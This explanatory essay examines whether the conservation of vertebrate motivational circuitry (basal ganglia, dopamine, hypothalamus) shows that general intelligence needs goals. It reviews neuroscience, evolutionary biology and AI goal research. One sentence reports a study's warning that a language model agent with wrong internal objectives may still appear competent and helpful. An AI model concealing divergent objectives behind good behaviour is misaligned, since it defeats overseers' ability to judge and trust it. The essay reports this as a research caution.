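# Does the evolutionary conservation of motivational circuitry show that general intelligence needs goals?

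## What is the argument, and what does it mean by "goals"?

Motivational circuitry is the set of brain systems that determine what an animal seeks or avoids and drive it to act. It consists mostly of the same parts in fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, monitors the body and brings on states such as hunger and thirst. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, runs many inborn reactions, such as turning towards a sudden noise. Neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger, signal events that matter to the animal and help it learn which actions worked. The basal ganglia, a group of cell clusters deep in the brain, select between competing actions. The pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, lies over these parts. In mammals, much of it has become the cortex, the outer sheet that handles much of perception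 and planning.

Lampreys, which are jawless fish, have much of this machinery too. *The Dopamine D2 Receptor Gene in Lamprey, Its Expression in the Striatum* puts the split between lampreys and the main vertebrate line at 560 million years ago, and reports that researchers have found every component of the basal ganglia in lampreys. A design that has lasted so long looks indispensable. If it is, and specifically to intelligence, then an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, would need goals to play the same part.

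Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Motivational circuitry is conserved: it has persisted, little changed, across many lineages of animals.
2. Whatever evolution conserves for that long is necessary.
3. What motivational circuitry is necessary for is general intelligence.
4. So general intelligence needs goals, and a goal-free general AI is impossible.

Step 1 depends on anatomical and genetic evidence of how much of the circuitry is conserved and how closely the versions match. Step 2 depends on whether long conservation shows that a trait is necessary, and on how many independent cases animals provide. A thousand species that inherited one design from one ancestor may count as a single case. Step 3 would fail if the brain's learning could be separated from its motivation, or if animals and people kept much of their intelligence when their motivation failed. Step 4 extends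 the result to machines. This step may need non-evolutionary arguments in addition to the evolutionary evidence, and current AI systems may be a counterexample.

Even if the first three steps were true, a defender would still have to fill two gaps to reach the fourth. Steps 1 to 3 are only about circuitry, and the word "goals" first appears in the conclusion. Step 2 is also about what is necessary for animals, while the conclusion is about anything that could ever be built.

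### Who defends it

Few authors defend every step of the argument. *The Missing Instinct*, an informal essay by harshdeepanand, comes closest. It starts from a midbrain survival centre common to lampreys and humans and ends with what current AI lacks, but it leaves open whether genuine intelligence requires that foundation. More often, writers reach the conclusion, or something close to it, through a different biological argument.

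Daeyeol Lee, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, counts it as a limitation of present AI that developers and users determine its goals (*Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the book *Birth of Intelligence*, 2020). Another passage of the book, quoted in The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021), says, "If AI is truly intelligent, it must have its own goals". Lee's reason is that intelligence is, by Lee's definition, the ability of living things to solve complex problems in many environments for the sake of their own replication. Without the reference to replication, Lee says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Q&A* (2020), there is no objective way to tell an intelligent solution from any other. Lee asked a student audience, "Who picks the problem?", according to the Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Defining intelligence* (2023). Natural selection sets the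 problem for an organism, but people set it for an AI, so Lee regards the machine's behaviour as an expression of its designers' intelligence.

This is an evolutionary case for step 4, but it makes no use of steps 1 to 3. Lee's examples of intelligence include the Venus flytrap, which counts the electrical impulses that its prey sets off, and *Lacrymaria*, a single-celled hunter with no nervous system. Neither has a hypothalamus. Lee's standard is also hard to state in terms of what an agent wants. The standard is gene replication, and Lee allows that brains sometimes pursue rewards that do nothing for their genes, as in addiction. An addict has goals in any ordinary sense, but not ones that count toward intelligence under Lee's definition.

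A second biological argument starts from the fact that organisms build and maintain themselves. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, hold that a truly general AI would have to refine its own goals, and so "must be capable of wanting something in the first place". Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that wanting comes from self-manufacture, in which a cell continually produces its own parts. On his account, the cell's most basic goal is to keep doing so, and nobody gave it that goal. He argues that algorithms have no such drive, and therefore no agency and no general intelligence. Bacteria count as agents on this account, so this argument doesn't depend on the conserved brain circuitry of vertebrates either.

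Other writers make weaker claims. Markose, Prescott and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow and general intelligence*, report that many of the editors of a journal collection on AGI think the general scope of human intelligence arises from the need to keep the body in a stable, living state. This is a claim about the origin of human intelligence. Suri, in *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation*, argues for giving machines motivation because robots still cope badly with the physical world. That leaves open whether a system that runs only in a data centre needs motivation.

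### A definition that leaves the question open

If intelligence is by definition the pursuit of one's own ends, as Lee has it, then a general intelligence without goals is a contradiction in terms, and no evidence from evolution is needed to rule it out. Roli and colleagues come close to the same position. They adopt a list of the defining characteristics of general intelligence that includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals" alongside reasoning, learning and common sense. Such definitions are common. *Mind Everywhere* borrows from the psychologist William James the idea that intelligence is the ability to reach the same goal in more than one way, and *On the construction of artificial general intelligence* makes intelligence a characteristic of goal-directed agents. There may be good reasons for defining intelligence this way, but the argument would then depend on those reasons,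 and evolution would only illustrate it.

A plainer definition of general intelligence suits the question better, namely the capacity to learn and to solve problems across many unfamiliar domains. It doesn't specify whose problems they are. The choice of definition affects whether existing systems count as generally intelligent. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes, writing that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Under Lee's definition, that claim is false regardless of what the systems can do, whereas judging it under the plainer definition requires examining their abilities.

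Something is a problem only relative to a goal, but the goal can belong to someone other than the solver. A person who brings a chemistry problem to a machine supplies the goal, and whether the machine can solve the problem is a separate question. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, deny that solving problems can be separated so easily from having goals. They argue that most real problems arrive ill-defined, and that a system that wants nothing cannot tell which features of a situation are relevant. This argument could turn out to be right or wrong, so a definition should not decide it in advance. It belongs with the other non-evolutionary reasons for thinking that general intelligence needs goals.

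### Five things that people call goals

"Goal" has at least five senses in this debate, and most of the trouble comes from sliding between them.

An innate drive, such as hunger or curiosity, is an inborn disposition to find certain things rewarding or aversive. Very simple animals have them. Suri cites the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and becomes more willing to cross an unpleasant barrier to food when it is hungry.

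A reward signal indicates whether what a learner has just done went well or badly. Reinforcement learning depends on this signal, because it trains a learner by making rewarded behaviour more likely. Rewards are closely related to drives, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Two subsystems*, treats as the components of the brain's reward function. In a deliberately simplified example, a squirrel's brainstem gives reward for burying nuts and a human's for gaining social status, so similar learning machinery acquires very different habits.

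A represented goal is an outcome that a system represents and uses to guide its choice of action. *GOALIATH*, a paper on the psychology of action, quotes a standard definition of goals as "internal representations of desired states". Byrnes gives the example of wanting to get out of debt. The hypothalamus and brainstem do not represent the concept of debt, so this goal cannot simply be a drive and has to draw on what the person has learned.

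Engineers train a learning system by adjusting it to improve a score, called the training objective. In pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, the score measures how well the model predicts text. The trained system need not represent this score or want it to be high.

In the last sense, a goal is a task that a user sets, such as translating a letter. Three familiar systems show how a system can have a goal in one of these senses but not in another.

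| Sense of "goal" | Thermostat | Foraging rat | Text predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate drive | No | Yes, hunger | No |
| Reward signal | No | Yes, from food | Not in pretraining; reinforcement learning adds one |
| Represented goal | Doubtful | Sometimes | Training does not require one |
| Training objective | No | No, unless natural selection counts | Yes, predicting text |
| Task set by a user | Yes, a temperature | No | Yes, once someone gives it a prompt |

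The thermostat's entry is doubtful because the device stores a target temperature but doesn't meet a stricter definition of a goal. People describe it as trying to reach that temperature, and *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) points out that we talk this way whether or not anything inside the device matches the description. The paper defines a goal as an internal state that the system commits to before it acts, can realise by different means as circumstances require, and maintains while it acts. An ordinary thermostat doesn't meet the second condition, because it goes on closing the same switch even if the boiler breaks.

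A rat may have a drive and a history of reward without acting on a represented goal. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* (Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo, 2014) sets two conditions for goal-directed action: the animal must know what its actions bring about, and it must choose between them using a representation of the outcome it desires. A classic experiment tests for both. Researchers train a rat to press a lever for food, then give it the same food with a treatment that causes nausea, and put it back in front of the lever. If the rat presses regardless, it is acting from habit. If it holds back, it must be using some representation of what the lever yields, because the nausea was paired with the food and never with the lever. Rats can hold back, but the same animal, with the same hunger and training, might do either, so neither the drive nor the reward signal guarantees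 that a represented goal controls what it does.

A text predictor, by contrast, has a training objective but no hunger. Because it has learned from many stories, it can continue one about a burglar and keep track of what the burglar wants without wanting anything itself. Researchers can find out whether it has represented goals by looking inside it. Sen Sharma and colleagues did this with a language model built for programming, giving it lists of two to four small coding tasks. They found an encoding of the next task on the list in 122 of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in a text to another. They could read off the coming operation about nine times in ten, three tokens (small units of text) before the model began to write the relevant code. When they copied the encoding into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the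 same operation there, in different code.

That is good evidence that the model represents a goal of a kind, but the goal comes from the prompt. According to the researchers, the model keeps re-reading the task from the prompt and comparing it with the work done so far, so without the prompt it has nothing to pursue. "Goal-free system" therefore means here a system with no represented goals of its own about the state of the world. Such a system may have had a training objective and may answer requests. Choosing goals is different from completing set tasks, and current models do it differently from people. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, let five models choose their own goals in an experiment borrowed from cognitive science. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most of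 the models seized on one solution and exploited it, or did surprisingly badly.

Outward success doesn't reliably show which of these goals a system has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong internal objectives may still look competent and helpful, because good behaviour happens to serve those objectives.

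### Holding the sense fixed

Now go back to the four steps and keep to one sense of "goal" throughout.

If goals are innate drives, the argument's early steps are relevant, since the hypothalamus and brainstem do supply drives. But the conclusion is then only that a general AI needs something like a drive. Byrnes accepts a similarly limited claim, that an AGI would need a curiosity drive early in training but could probably do without it later, once it had learned that seeking information is useful. Byrnes regards hunger and the social drives as inessential. Byrnes does expect AGIs to have goals, often dangerous ones, but the claim about curiosity doesn't imply that they will. A system could be curious during training and finish with no represented goal of its own.

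If "goals" means represented goals, the conclusion is a substantial claim, but step 1 is no longer supported. Anatomists can see that a lamprey has dopamine neurons, but finding out whether it represents the outcomes it seeks would take an experiment like the one with the rat and the lever. If "goals" means training objectives, the conclusion is true but uninformative, because every trained system has had one. If it means goals given by a user, the lamprey isn't evidence for the conclusion, because lampreys don't have users.

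The obvious way to repair the argument is to connect drives with represented goals. Verschure and colleagues do this with a theory in which an animal builds its goals up from predefined bodily needs, so that even the ambition to become an expert on Byzantine culture has its roots in things like the need for nutrients. If they are right, animals get their goals from drives. But the argument requires that nothing could become generally intelligent without acquiring goals from somewhere, and a theory of how the mammalian brain acquires goals cannot establish that.

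### Necessary for whom?

The other gap concerns the word "necessary". A trait is locally necessary when organisms already built around it cannot do without it. It is generally necessary for a capacity when no system of any design could have that capacity without it. Feathers are locally necessary for flight in birds, since a pigeon with plucked wings cannot fly, but they are not generally necessary, because bats and aeroplanes fly without them.

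Conservation bears most directly on the local kind. If every lineage that lost its dopamine neurons died out, that would show that vertebrates need them, given how vertebrates develop and what else in their brains relies on dopamine, but step 4 requires the general kind. Even someone who accepts that intelligence is fundamentally adaptation can still resist the step. *Self-Concern Across Scales*, for example, holds that this view of intelligence places no actual biological requirements on AI.

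The two kinds of necessity also require different evidence. Breeding or surgery can test whether a mouse manages without some part of its brain. For a claim about every possible design, one generally intelligent system without goals, living or built, would be enough to refute it. Examples of motivated animals could not prove that claim on their own, however many there were, because the dispute is about designs that never evolved.

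## How much of the brain's motivational circuitry is conserved?

The first step of the argument is a claim about anatomy, and lampreys are its hardest test because no living vertebrates are more distantly related to humans than lampreys and their relatives the hagfish. Lampreys split from the main vertebrate line about 560 million years ago. *A lamprey neural cell type atlas* (Lamanna, Hervas-Sotomayor and colleagues, 2023) gives a range of 515 to 645 million. A lamprey is not a human ancestor, and its line has been evolving for just as long as the human one. But when a lamprey and a mouse share an elaborate feature, both most likely inherited it from their last common ancestor. Biologists call such inherited similarity homology, as opposed to convergence, in which similar features evolve separately.

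### How the basal ganglia select an action

Circuits in a lamprey's brainstem and spinal cord let it swim, steer, move its eyes and feed, but the animal also needs a way to select when each movement happens. Grillner, Robertson and Stephenson-Jones (2013) explain in *The evolutionary origin of the vertebrate basal ganglia* that the basal ganglia do this by holding all the movements back and releasing them selectively.

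The output neurons of the basal ganglia fire constantly, even when the animal is at rest. They release GABA, a chemical messenger that inhibits other neurons, onto the movement centres of the brainstem, which stay inactive as long as the inhibition lasts. To start a movement, the basal ganglia stop inhibiting one centre while continuing to inhibit the others.

The interruption begins in the striatum, the part of the basal ganglia that receives signals from the pallium and from the thalamus, which relays sensory information. Two pathways with opposite effects lead from the striatum to the output neurons. In the direct pathway, striatal neurons silence a particular group of output neurons, so the movement centre that group was inhibiting becomes active and the animal moves. In the indirect pathway, striatal neurons inhibit the outer part of the pallidum, another cluster in the basal ganglia,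 which normally inhibits a third cluster, the subthalamic nucleus. The subthalamic nucleus then becomes more active and excites the output neurons, which inhibit the movement centres more strongly. A connection from the pallium to the subthalamic nucleus that bypasses the striatum can probably stop a movement already under way.

Dopamine makes neurons of the direct pathway easier to excite, through their D1 receptors, and neurons of the indirect pathway harder to excite, through their D2 receptors. More dopamine therefore favours movement, and less favours staying still. People with Parkinson's disease, who have too little dopamine, struggle to start moving, and Grillner and colleagues report that a shortage produces similar symptoms in every vertebrate studied so far, including the lamprey. Too much dopamine, for instance from medication, can cause involuntary movements. In addition to maintaining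 a steady level of dopamine, dopamine neurons fire in short bursts when something new appears or the animal anticipates a reward, and they briefly fall quiet during unpleasant events.

This "go" and "no-go" account is a simplification. According to *The External Globus Pallidus is a Basal Ganglia Output Hub*, the outer pallidum also sends signals to the cortex, thalamus and brainstem, and through it the D2 neurons can promote behaviour as well as suppress it. The account also leaves out how the brain ranks competing movements. An animal can walk while chewing but cannot turn left and right at the same time, and Grillner and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanism that gives one movement priority is not yet understood.

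### The lamprey's version

Before 2011, anatomists knew that lampreys had a striatum, but some had reported that lampreys lacked a pallidum. Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute then looked for the whole circuit. They stained brain tissue with antibodies to see which chemicals each neuron contained. They also injected tracers that travel along nerve fibres to see which regions connect to which, and recorded the electrical activity of single neurons through fine glass pipettes.

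*Evolution of the subcortical circuits controlling goal-directed behaviour* (Stephenson-Jones, 2012), a doctoral thesis built around this work, reports that all the main parts were present. Striatal neurons containing substance P, a small signalling molecule, connect directly to the output neurons. Those containing enkephalin, another such molecule, reach the output neurons through the outer pallidum and the subthalamic nucleus. The same two molecules mark the direct and indirect pathways in mammals.

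The resemblance extends to the properties of individual cells and synapses. In both lampreys and mammals, striatal neurons have a kind of potassium channel that keeps them from firing until strong input arrives. When researchers repeatedly stimulate the fibres from a lamprey's pallium, the responses in the striatum grow stronger, whereas repeated stimulation of the fibres from the thalamus produces weaker and weaker responses. Rodents show the same pattern. These details are better evidence of homology than the circuit's overall function. Most animals would benefit from a way of choosing between movements, so two lineages could easily evolve one independently. They would be much less likely to independently evolve the same marker molecules, receptors and synaptic quirks.

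Most of this evidence about wiring comes from one laboratory, but Lamanna and colleagues provided an independent check by measuring gene activity in 159,381 cells from the brains of larval and adult sea lampreys. The broad families of cell types in the adult lampreys matched those in mice well. The lamprey's dopamine neurons included a group that they accept as the counterpart of the mammalian cells that supply the striatum with dopamine.

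Lamanna and colleagues disagreed with the Karolinska group, however, about where the lamprey's striatum is. The region that anatomists traditionally call the striatum contains cells whose active genes resemble those of the mammalian amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions. The cells with the genetic profile of striatal neurons lie nearby, in an area that anatomists had assigned to the preoptic region. Their active genes include those for substance P and enkephalin, which the earlier work had used as markers. Lamanna and colleagues propose renaming both regions.

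If they are right, lampreys still have a striatum, and the connections that the Karolinska group traced still exist. But the region that matches the mammalian striatum in wiring would differ from the one that matches it in gene activity, and the claim that the entire circuit has survived part by part would need revising. The evidence that the cell types themselves are conserved is stronger. He, Streelman and Qiu (2026), in *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs*, combined data on about 300,000 forebrain cells from eleven vertebrates, from the lamprey to humans. D1 and D2 striatal neurons grouped more by type than by species. In general, a cell type differed less between species than it did from other cell types, although lamprey neurons differed most from the rest.

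### A separate circuit for evaluating actions

An animal gains little from selecting actions if it cannot learn from their results. *Independent circuits in the basal ganglia* (Stephenson-Jones, Kardamakis and colleagues, 2013) reports that lampreys have a second basal ganglia circuit, alongside the direct and indirect pathways, that is suited to this learning.

The circuit works through the habenula, a small pair of structures above the thalamus. A distinct group of neurons in the pallidum excites the outer, or lateral, habenula, which reduces the activity of dopamine neurons, mainly through an inhibitory relay. Signals from the pallium can excite these pallidal neurons, which increases the habenula's activity and lowers dopamine. Patches of the striatum called striosomes can inhibit the same pallidal neurons, which reduces the habenula's activity and lets dopamine rise. The dopamine neurons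 also inhibit the pallidal neurons, forming a feedback loop.

In mammals, the lateral habenula helps produce the brief dip in dopamine that accompanies an unpleasant event, and this dip makes an animal less likely to repeat what it just did. Lampreys have the connections for the same process. It is less certain whether they use them to learn in the same way, because the evidence consists of anatomy and recordings from neurons, without tests of lampreys learning from good and bad outcomes. Stephenson-Jones concluded only that the lateral habenula "may" regulate learning and motivation in lampreys as it does in mammals.

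### The brainstem and the hypothalamus

The basal ganglia are the best-studied part of the conserved circuitry, but hunger, fear and attraction depend on structures beneath them that appear to be older. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* (Suryanarayana, Robertson and Grillner, 2022) compares several of these structures in lampreys and mammals. The roof of the midbrain, called the tectum in lampreys, contains a map of the space around the animal. Stimulating one point on the map turns the eyes and body towards the matching place. Separate neurons there produce evasive movements, which a rapidly growing shadow triggers in both lampreys and mammals. In both groups, striking events that register in this map also excite the dopamine neurons.

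The periaqueductal grey, deeper in the midbrain, triggers freezing, flight and threatening calls in mammals. Its lamprey counterpart has almost the same inputs and outputs. These brainstem centres can produce whole movements on their own, but Suryanarayana and colleagues say that the forebrain adapts the movements to the animal's needs.

The widest comparison of the hypothalamus is older and uses a different kind of evidence. In *Evolution of a Vertebrate Social Decision-Making Network*, O'Connell and Hofmann (2012) gathered published images of brain tissue from 88 species of mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and bony fish. They covered 12 brain regions that make up two overlapping circuits. One circuit consists largely of the hypothalamus and neighbouring areas and regulates mating, aggression and parental care. The other is the dopamine reward system, which includes the striatum. For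 each region, they recorded whether the products of 10 genes were present, including sex hormone receptors, the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin, and an enzyme needed to make dopamine.

They then placed the results on the vertebrate family tree and calculated the smallest number of changes that could explain them. A score of zero means that a pattern has not changed since the ancestors of land vertebrates and ray-finned fish diverged about 450 million years ago. Most scores were low. The preoptic area, which lies at the front of the hypothalamus and coordinates basic bodily functions and behaviours, scored zero on average, as did part of the amygdala. The striatum had the highest average, at 0.7.

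The striatum's last place is consistent with the lamprey research, which centred on it, because the Karolinska group compared how neurons connect and respond, whereas O'Connell and Hofmann compared whether each of ten substances was present in a region. O'Connell and Hofmann suggest that the chemical changes reflect a shift in the striatum's inputs, which came to include far more signals from the pallium as land vertebrates, and then mammals, evolved.

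They also found that the locations of receptors had changed less than those of the cells that produce the matching messengers. By their measure, the distribution of oxytocin receptors had not changed at all, while the cells that make oxytocin had appeared in new places. A receptor needs a good deal of other machinery inside the cell to work, which may make its location harder to change.

O'Connell and Hofmann acknowledge limits to their method. A record of presence or absence misses differences in amount, which account for most of the variation between closely related species. They left out several relevant chemical systems, including the opioids and the D2 receptor, for lack of data. They also excluded the prefrontal cortex, a part of the mammalian reward system, because nobody is sure what it corresponds to in other vertebrates. Their data did not include lampreys, so their results cover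 about 450 million years rather than 560 million.

Gene-activity data have since filled part of that gap. Lamanna and colleagues found that the lamprey's hypothalamus produces many of the signalling molecules found in mammals, including neuropeptide Y, which promotes eating in mammals. At a finer scale, the match is looser even between two mammals. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* sorted neurons into 413 human and 320 mouse types and found no mouse counterpart for 131 of the human types, or 32 per cent. Some of the mismatch arose because the two datasets did not cover exactly the same areas.

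### Did the circuitry begin before the vertebrates?

Amphioxus, a small fish-shaped sea animal without a backbone, is one of the vertebrates' closest living relatives. If the vertebrate circuitry were much older than the vertebrates, amphioxus would be an obvious place to find it. *Whole-genome duplication shaped cell-type evolution in the vertebrate brain* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared amphioxus brain cells with those of humans, mice, lizards and lampreys. The four vertebrates had the same main families of cells, each with its own set of regulatory genes. Most amphioxus neurons resembled several of these families at once rather than matching any one of them.

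Because the enormous growth of the vertebrate cortex might have distorted the comparison, Zhu and colleagues repeated it for the hypothalamus alone. Amphioxus has dopamine neurons and hormone-releasing cells that seem to do similar jobs to those in a mouse's hypothalamus, but different key genes control them. The researchers conclude that most of the cell families arose in early vertebrates, after the split from amphioxus. They think a whole-genome duplication helped by supplying spare copies of regulatory genes, which different cell types could then use differently. Amphioxus may still have the beginnings of a forebrain. Suryanarayana and colleagues mention a candidate region with few cells, some of them dopamine neurons.

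Some researchers nevertheless trace the circuitry back much further, to the last common ancestor of vertebrates and insects, which lived more than 540 million years ago. Their main evidence is the central complex, a set of connected structures across the middle of the insect brain. Fiore, Dolan and colleagues (2015) argue in *Evolutionarily conserved mechanisms for the selection and maintenance of behavioural activity* that the central complex is homologous to the basal ganglia. Nicholas Strausfeld and Frank Hirth, who co-wrote the paper, are the idea's leading proponents.

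Part of their case is that the insect central complex and the basal ganglia have similar functions. Insects with a damaged central complex have trouble starting voluntary movements, somewhat as people with basal ganglia disease do. A cockroach whose brain has been cut off from its nerve cord will still walk when something touches its abdomen, but it cannot change direction in response to anything new. In fruit flies, one type of neuron in the central complex is involved in choosing between opposing visual cues, and another in learning where to find the cool spot on a hot floor. The two structures also have a similar layout, with parallel, partly separate loops for processing information, and dopamine modulates both.

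The other part concerns development. In both groups, the structures grow from stem cells at the base of the embryonic forebrain. Each stem cell produces its neurons in a fixed order, and when a neuron is born helps determine what it becomes. Fiore and colleagues also point to related genes that specify the two systems. Even so, they only "speculate" that the systems have a common origin.

Insect and vertebrate decision circuits may instead have evolved their similarities separately, and the theory of decision-making gives this view some support. *Decision-making and action selection in insects* (Barron, Gurney and colleagues, 2015) reviews models in which separate channels accumulate evidence for competing options. Mathematical analysis shows that the simplest design, a race between independent channels, is suboptimal. To decide well, the channels have to interact, usually by inhibiting one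 another, so that a single option wins. If so, natural selection could have produced inhibitory competition separately in insects and vertebrates because it improves decisions, and similarity in function and general layout would be weak evidence for a common origin.

Barron and colleagues also place action selection outside the central complex, at least for responses to smells. In their account, the decisive signals come together in the lateral protocerebrum, a region towards the side of the insect brain. So the central complex may not be the only part of the insect brain that resembles the basal ganglia.

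The evidence from development is harder to explain by convergence, though it may show less than a shared circuit. Insects and vertebrates could have inherited the same genes for laying out the front of a nervous system and then evolved different circuits. Amphioxus descends from the same common ancestor, so if that ancestor had a circuit like the basal ganglia, amphioxus must have lost it or simplified it until its cells no longer matched the vertebrate families. Animals do lose complex organs, but a common origin requires the added assumption that this happened in amphioxus. For now, the homology is well established from lampreys to humans and unproven between insects and vertebrates. Whether it extends to insects affects how many separate cases of motivational circuitry animals provide.

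The chemistry of reward can also differ between insects and vertebrates. When a honeybee tastes sugar, a neuron called VUMmx1 releases octopamine, a relative of noradrenaline, into the areas that process smells, including the mushroom body, the insect brain's main centre for learning about odours. Barron and colleagues explain that the octopamine is thought to strengthen the connections between a smell and the bee's feeding response, so that the bee later extends its tongue to the smell alone. Dopamine plays a comparable role in learning in vertebrates.

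Fruit flies use dopamine as well as octopamine to signal reward, so the two chemicals do not neatly separate insects from vertebrates. The flies' dopamine neurons supply separate compartments of the mushroom body, and some signal sugar while others signal punishment. Octopamine produces part of its effect by acting on those dopamine neurons. Insects and vertebrates most clearly share an arrangement in which an event that matters to the animal triggers a chemical signal that changes its future responses.

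### What has changed

In vertebrates, "conserved" can refer to genes, wiring or a circuit's role in behaviour, and any of these can change while the others stay much the same.

A cell type can persist across species while the genes that distinguish it change. *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia* (Johansen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared 1.8 million cell nuclei from humans, macaques and marmosets with existing mouse data and identified 61 cell types that have persisted for 80 million years. Yet the genes that distinguish D1 from D2 neurons had diverged more between species than other highly variable genes had. One gene that marks striosomes in rodents does not mark them in primates, although primates still have striosomes. The atlas also describes a previously unrecognised kind of D2 neuron that mixes features of striosome cells and their neighbours. It makes up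 about one per cent of the main striatal neurons, so earlier surveys could easily have missed it.

*Molecular diversity and evolution of neuron types in the amniote brain* (2022) compared neuron types in lizards and mice and found both conserved and divergent types within the same broad classes. The paper concludes that the brain does not divide simply into ancestral and new areas, which counts against the popular picture of an ancient, unchanging core with modern layers on top.

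The position of the dopamine cells has varied especially widely. Of the ten gene products that O'Connell and Hofmann tracked, the dopamine-making enzyme varied most in location. Its location differed more among teleosts, the largest group of bony fish, than among other vertebrates, perhaps because teleosts are an old group or because their ancestors underwent an extra genome duplication. In lampreys and teleosts, the cells that correspond to the mammalian midbrain dopamine neurons lie in front of the midbrain.

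Several connections also differ. The table lists the main differences between lampreys and mammals, as described by Suryanarayana and colleagues, Stephenson-Jones, *The Dopamine D2 Receptor Gene in Lamprey* and *Circuits regulating pleasure and happiness*.

| Feature | Lampreys | Mammals |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine cells that supply the striatum | Just in front of the midbrain | In and around the midbrain |
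| Inner and outer pallidum | Intermingled, as in birds | Separate |
| Striatum | No clear upper and lower divisions | Upper and lower divisions |
| Main target of basal ganglia output | Brainstem | Cortex, by way of the thalamus |
| Inputs to the medial habenula | Mostly from the senses | From areas involved in emotion |

The medial habenula, the inner part of the habenula, sends signals through a relay to regions that control fight and flight in both lampreys and mammals. Only its inputs differ. Stephenson-Jones suggests that the circuit has kept its role while the circumstances that activate it have changed. Breathing is a clearer example of this pattern. Suryanarayana and colleagues point out that very similar groups of brainstem neurons drive a lamprey's gills and a mammal's lungs.

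The basal ganglia have changed the most in their behavioural role. Grillner and colleagues propose that the lamprey's basal ganglia consist of a few modules, each of which has its own direct and indirect pathways and controls one kind of movement, such as swimming or moving the eyes. On their account, vertebrates gained more modules of the same design as their behaviour became more varied. In mammals, some basal ganglia loops run through areas of the cortex that deal with thought and emotion. Biologists call this reuse of an existing structure for a new purpose exaptation. The proposal fits the anatomy, but it is inferred from comparing lampreys with mammals, and nobody has counted the modules in the species between them on the vertebrate tree.

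It is also unclear how much the loops through the cortex contribute. Grillner and colleagues describe cats that had lost their neocortex, the layered part of the cortex found only in mammals, but kept the rest of the forebrain. The cats still searched for food and ate it, which suggests that the older route from the basal ganglia to the brainstem is enough for simple goal-directed behaviour. Grillner and colleagues also mention that surgeons treat Parkinson's tremor by destroying part of the pallidum or thalamus on one side of the brain, apparently with no reported effect on thinking or emotion. This is weaker evidence because the loops on the other side remain intact.

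The clearest shared role of the basal ganglia in lampreys and humans is therefore to control basic behaviour: moving, steering, feeding, and approaching some things while escaping from others. Their role in human thought came later. We can't infer its age from the 560 million years that separate the two species, even if the cells and connections that make it possible are that old.

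## Does long conservation show that a trait is necessary?

The second step of the argument is that motivational circuitry must be necessary because it has lasted for more than half a billion years. This inference holds only if alternatives kept arising and dying out. That happens under purifying selection, also called negative selection. Mutations keep producing animals that depart from an existing trait, those animals leave fewer descendants, and the trait stays as it was. Positive selection, by contrast, spreads a new variant because it works better than the old one.

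An altered trait can fail because the original is the best possible solution, or because the rest of the animal has come to rely on the original, whatever its merits. Biologists have disagreed since the nineteenth century about how often each reason applies.

### When does a trait have a conserved function?

A trait can look the same in many species without purifying selection. Sterner, Elliott and Wideman, in *An account of conserved functions and how biologists use them*, point out that other genes or the environment may cushion a trait so well that mutations rarely alter it, or that the lineages in which it did vary may have died out by chance. They say that a trait has a conserved function in a set of lineages only if it meets four conditions:

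1. The lineages inherited the trait from a single origin in a common ancestor.
2. Since then, the trait has helped organisms survive and reproduce in the same way in every lineage.
3. Heritable variation in the trait has occurred in every lineage.
4. The trait has stayed constant because natural selection has acted against its loss or modification.

Shared marker molecules and unusual synaptic features indicate that motivational circuitry has a common origin in vertebrates, from lampreys to humans. A common origin for vertebrate and insect circuitry is unproven.

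The requirement of a constant role is harder to meet. If a gene takes on a new function in some lineages and keeps its old one in others, Sterner and colleagues would say that the gene is conserved but its function is not conserved across the whole group. The basal ganglia are similar because their role in human thought came later than their role in selecting movements. Even if conservation proved necessity, it would prove only that vertebrates need the circuitry for selecting basic actions. The argument would still have to connect this with general intelligence.

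Heritable variation has certainly occurred in details such as the position of the dopamine cells, but this does not show that any animals have varied in whether they have the circuitry at all. If no vertebrate embryo has ever developed a working brain organised without basal ganglia, natural selection has never acted on the difference between having them and lacking them.

Geneticists have a standard test for the last condition, but it works on proteins. Under purifying selection, a protein changes more slowly than chance would predict, and the parts that matter most to its chemistry change slowest. No equivalent test exists for brain wiring, so the evidence is indirect. Vertebrates short of dopamine struggle to start moving, and such animals are unlikely to leave many offspring. Purifying selection has therefore probably preserved the circuitry, at least for selecting and driving basic actions.

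### What an adaptationist would conclude

Adaptationism is a family of views on which natural selection is central to evolution. Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, distinguishes an empirical, an explanatory and a methodological kind. Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is so powerful, and so little constrained, that biologists can largely predict and explain what evolves by considering selection alone. Explanatory adaptationism holds that the most important question in biology is why organisms appear designed, and that selection is the answer. Methodological adaptationism holds that researchers should look for adaptations first.

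None of these implies the others. Godfrey-Smith suspects that the biologist Richard Dawkins accepts the explanatory kind without the empirical kind. Someone with that combination of views could hold that selection accounts for only one per cent of molecular genetic change, but that this one per cent produced eyes and wings.

The argument about motivational circuitry needs empirical adaptationism. Advice to look for adaptations first cannot establish that a trait is necessary, and selection could explain every eye and wing even if some long-lived traits are not the best available.

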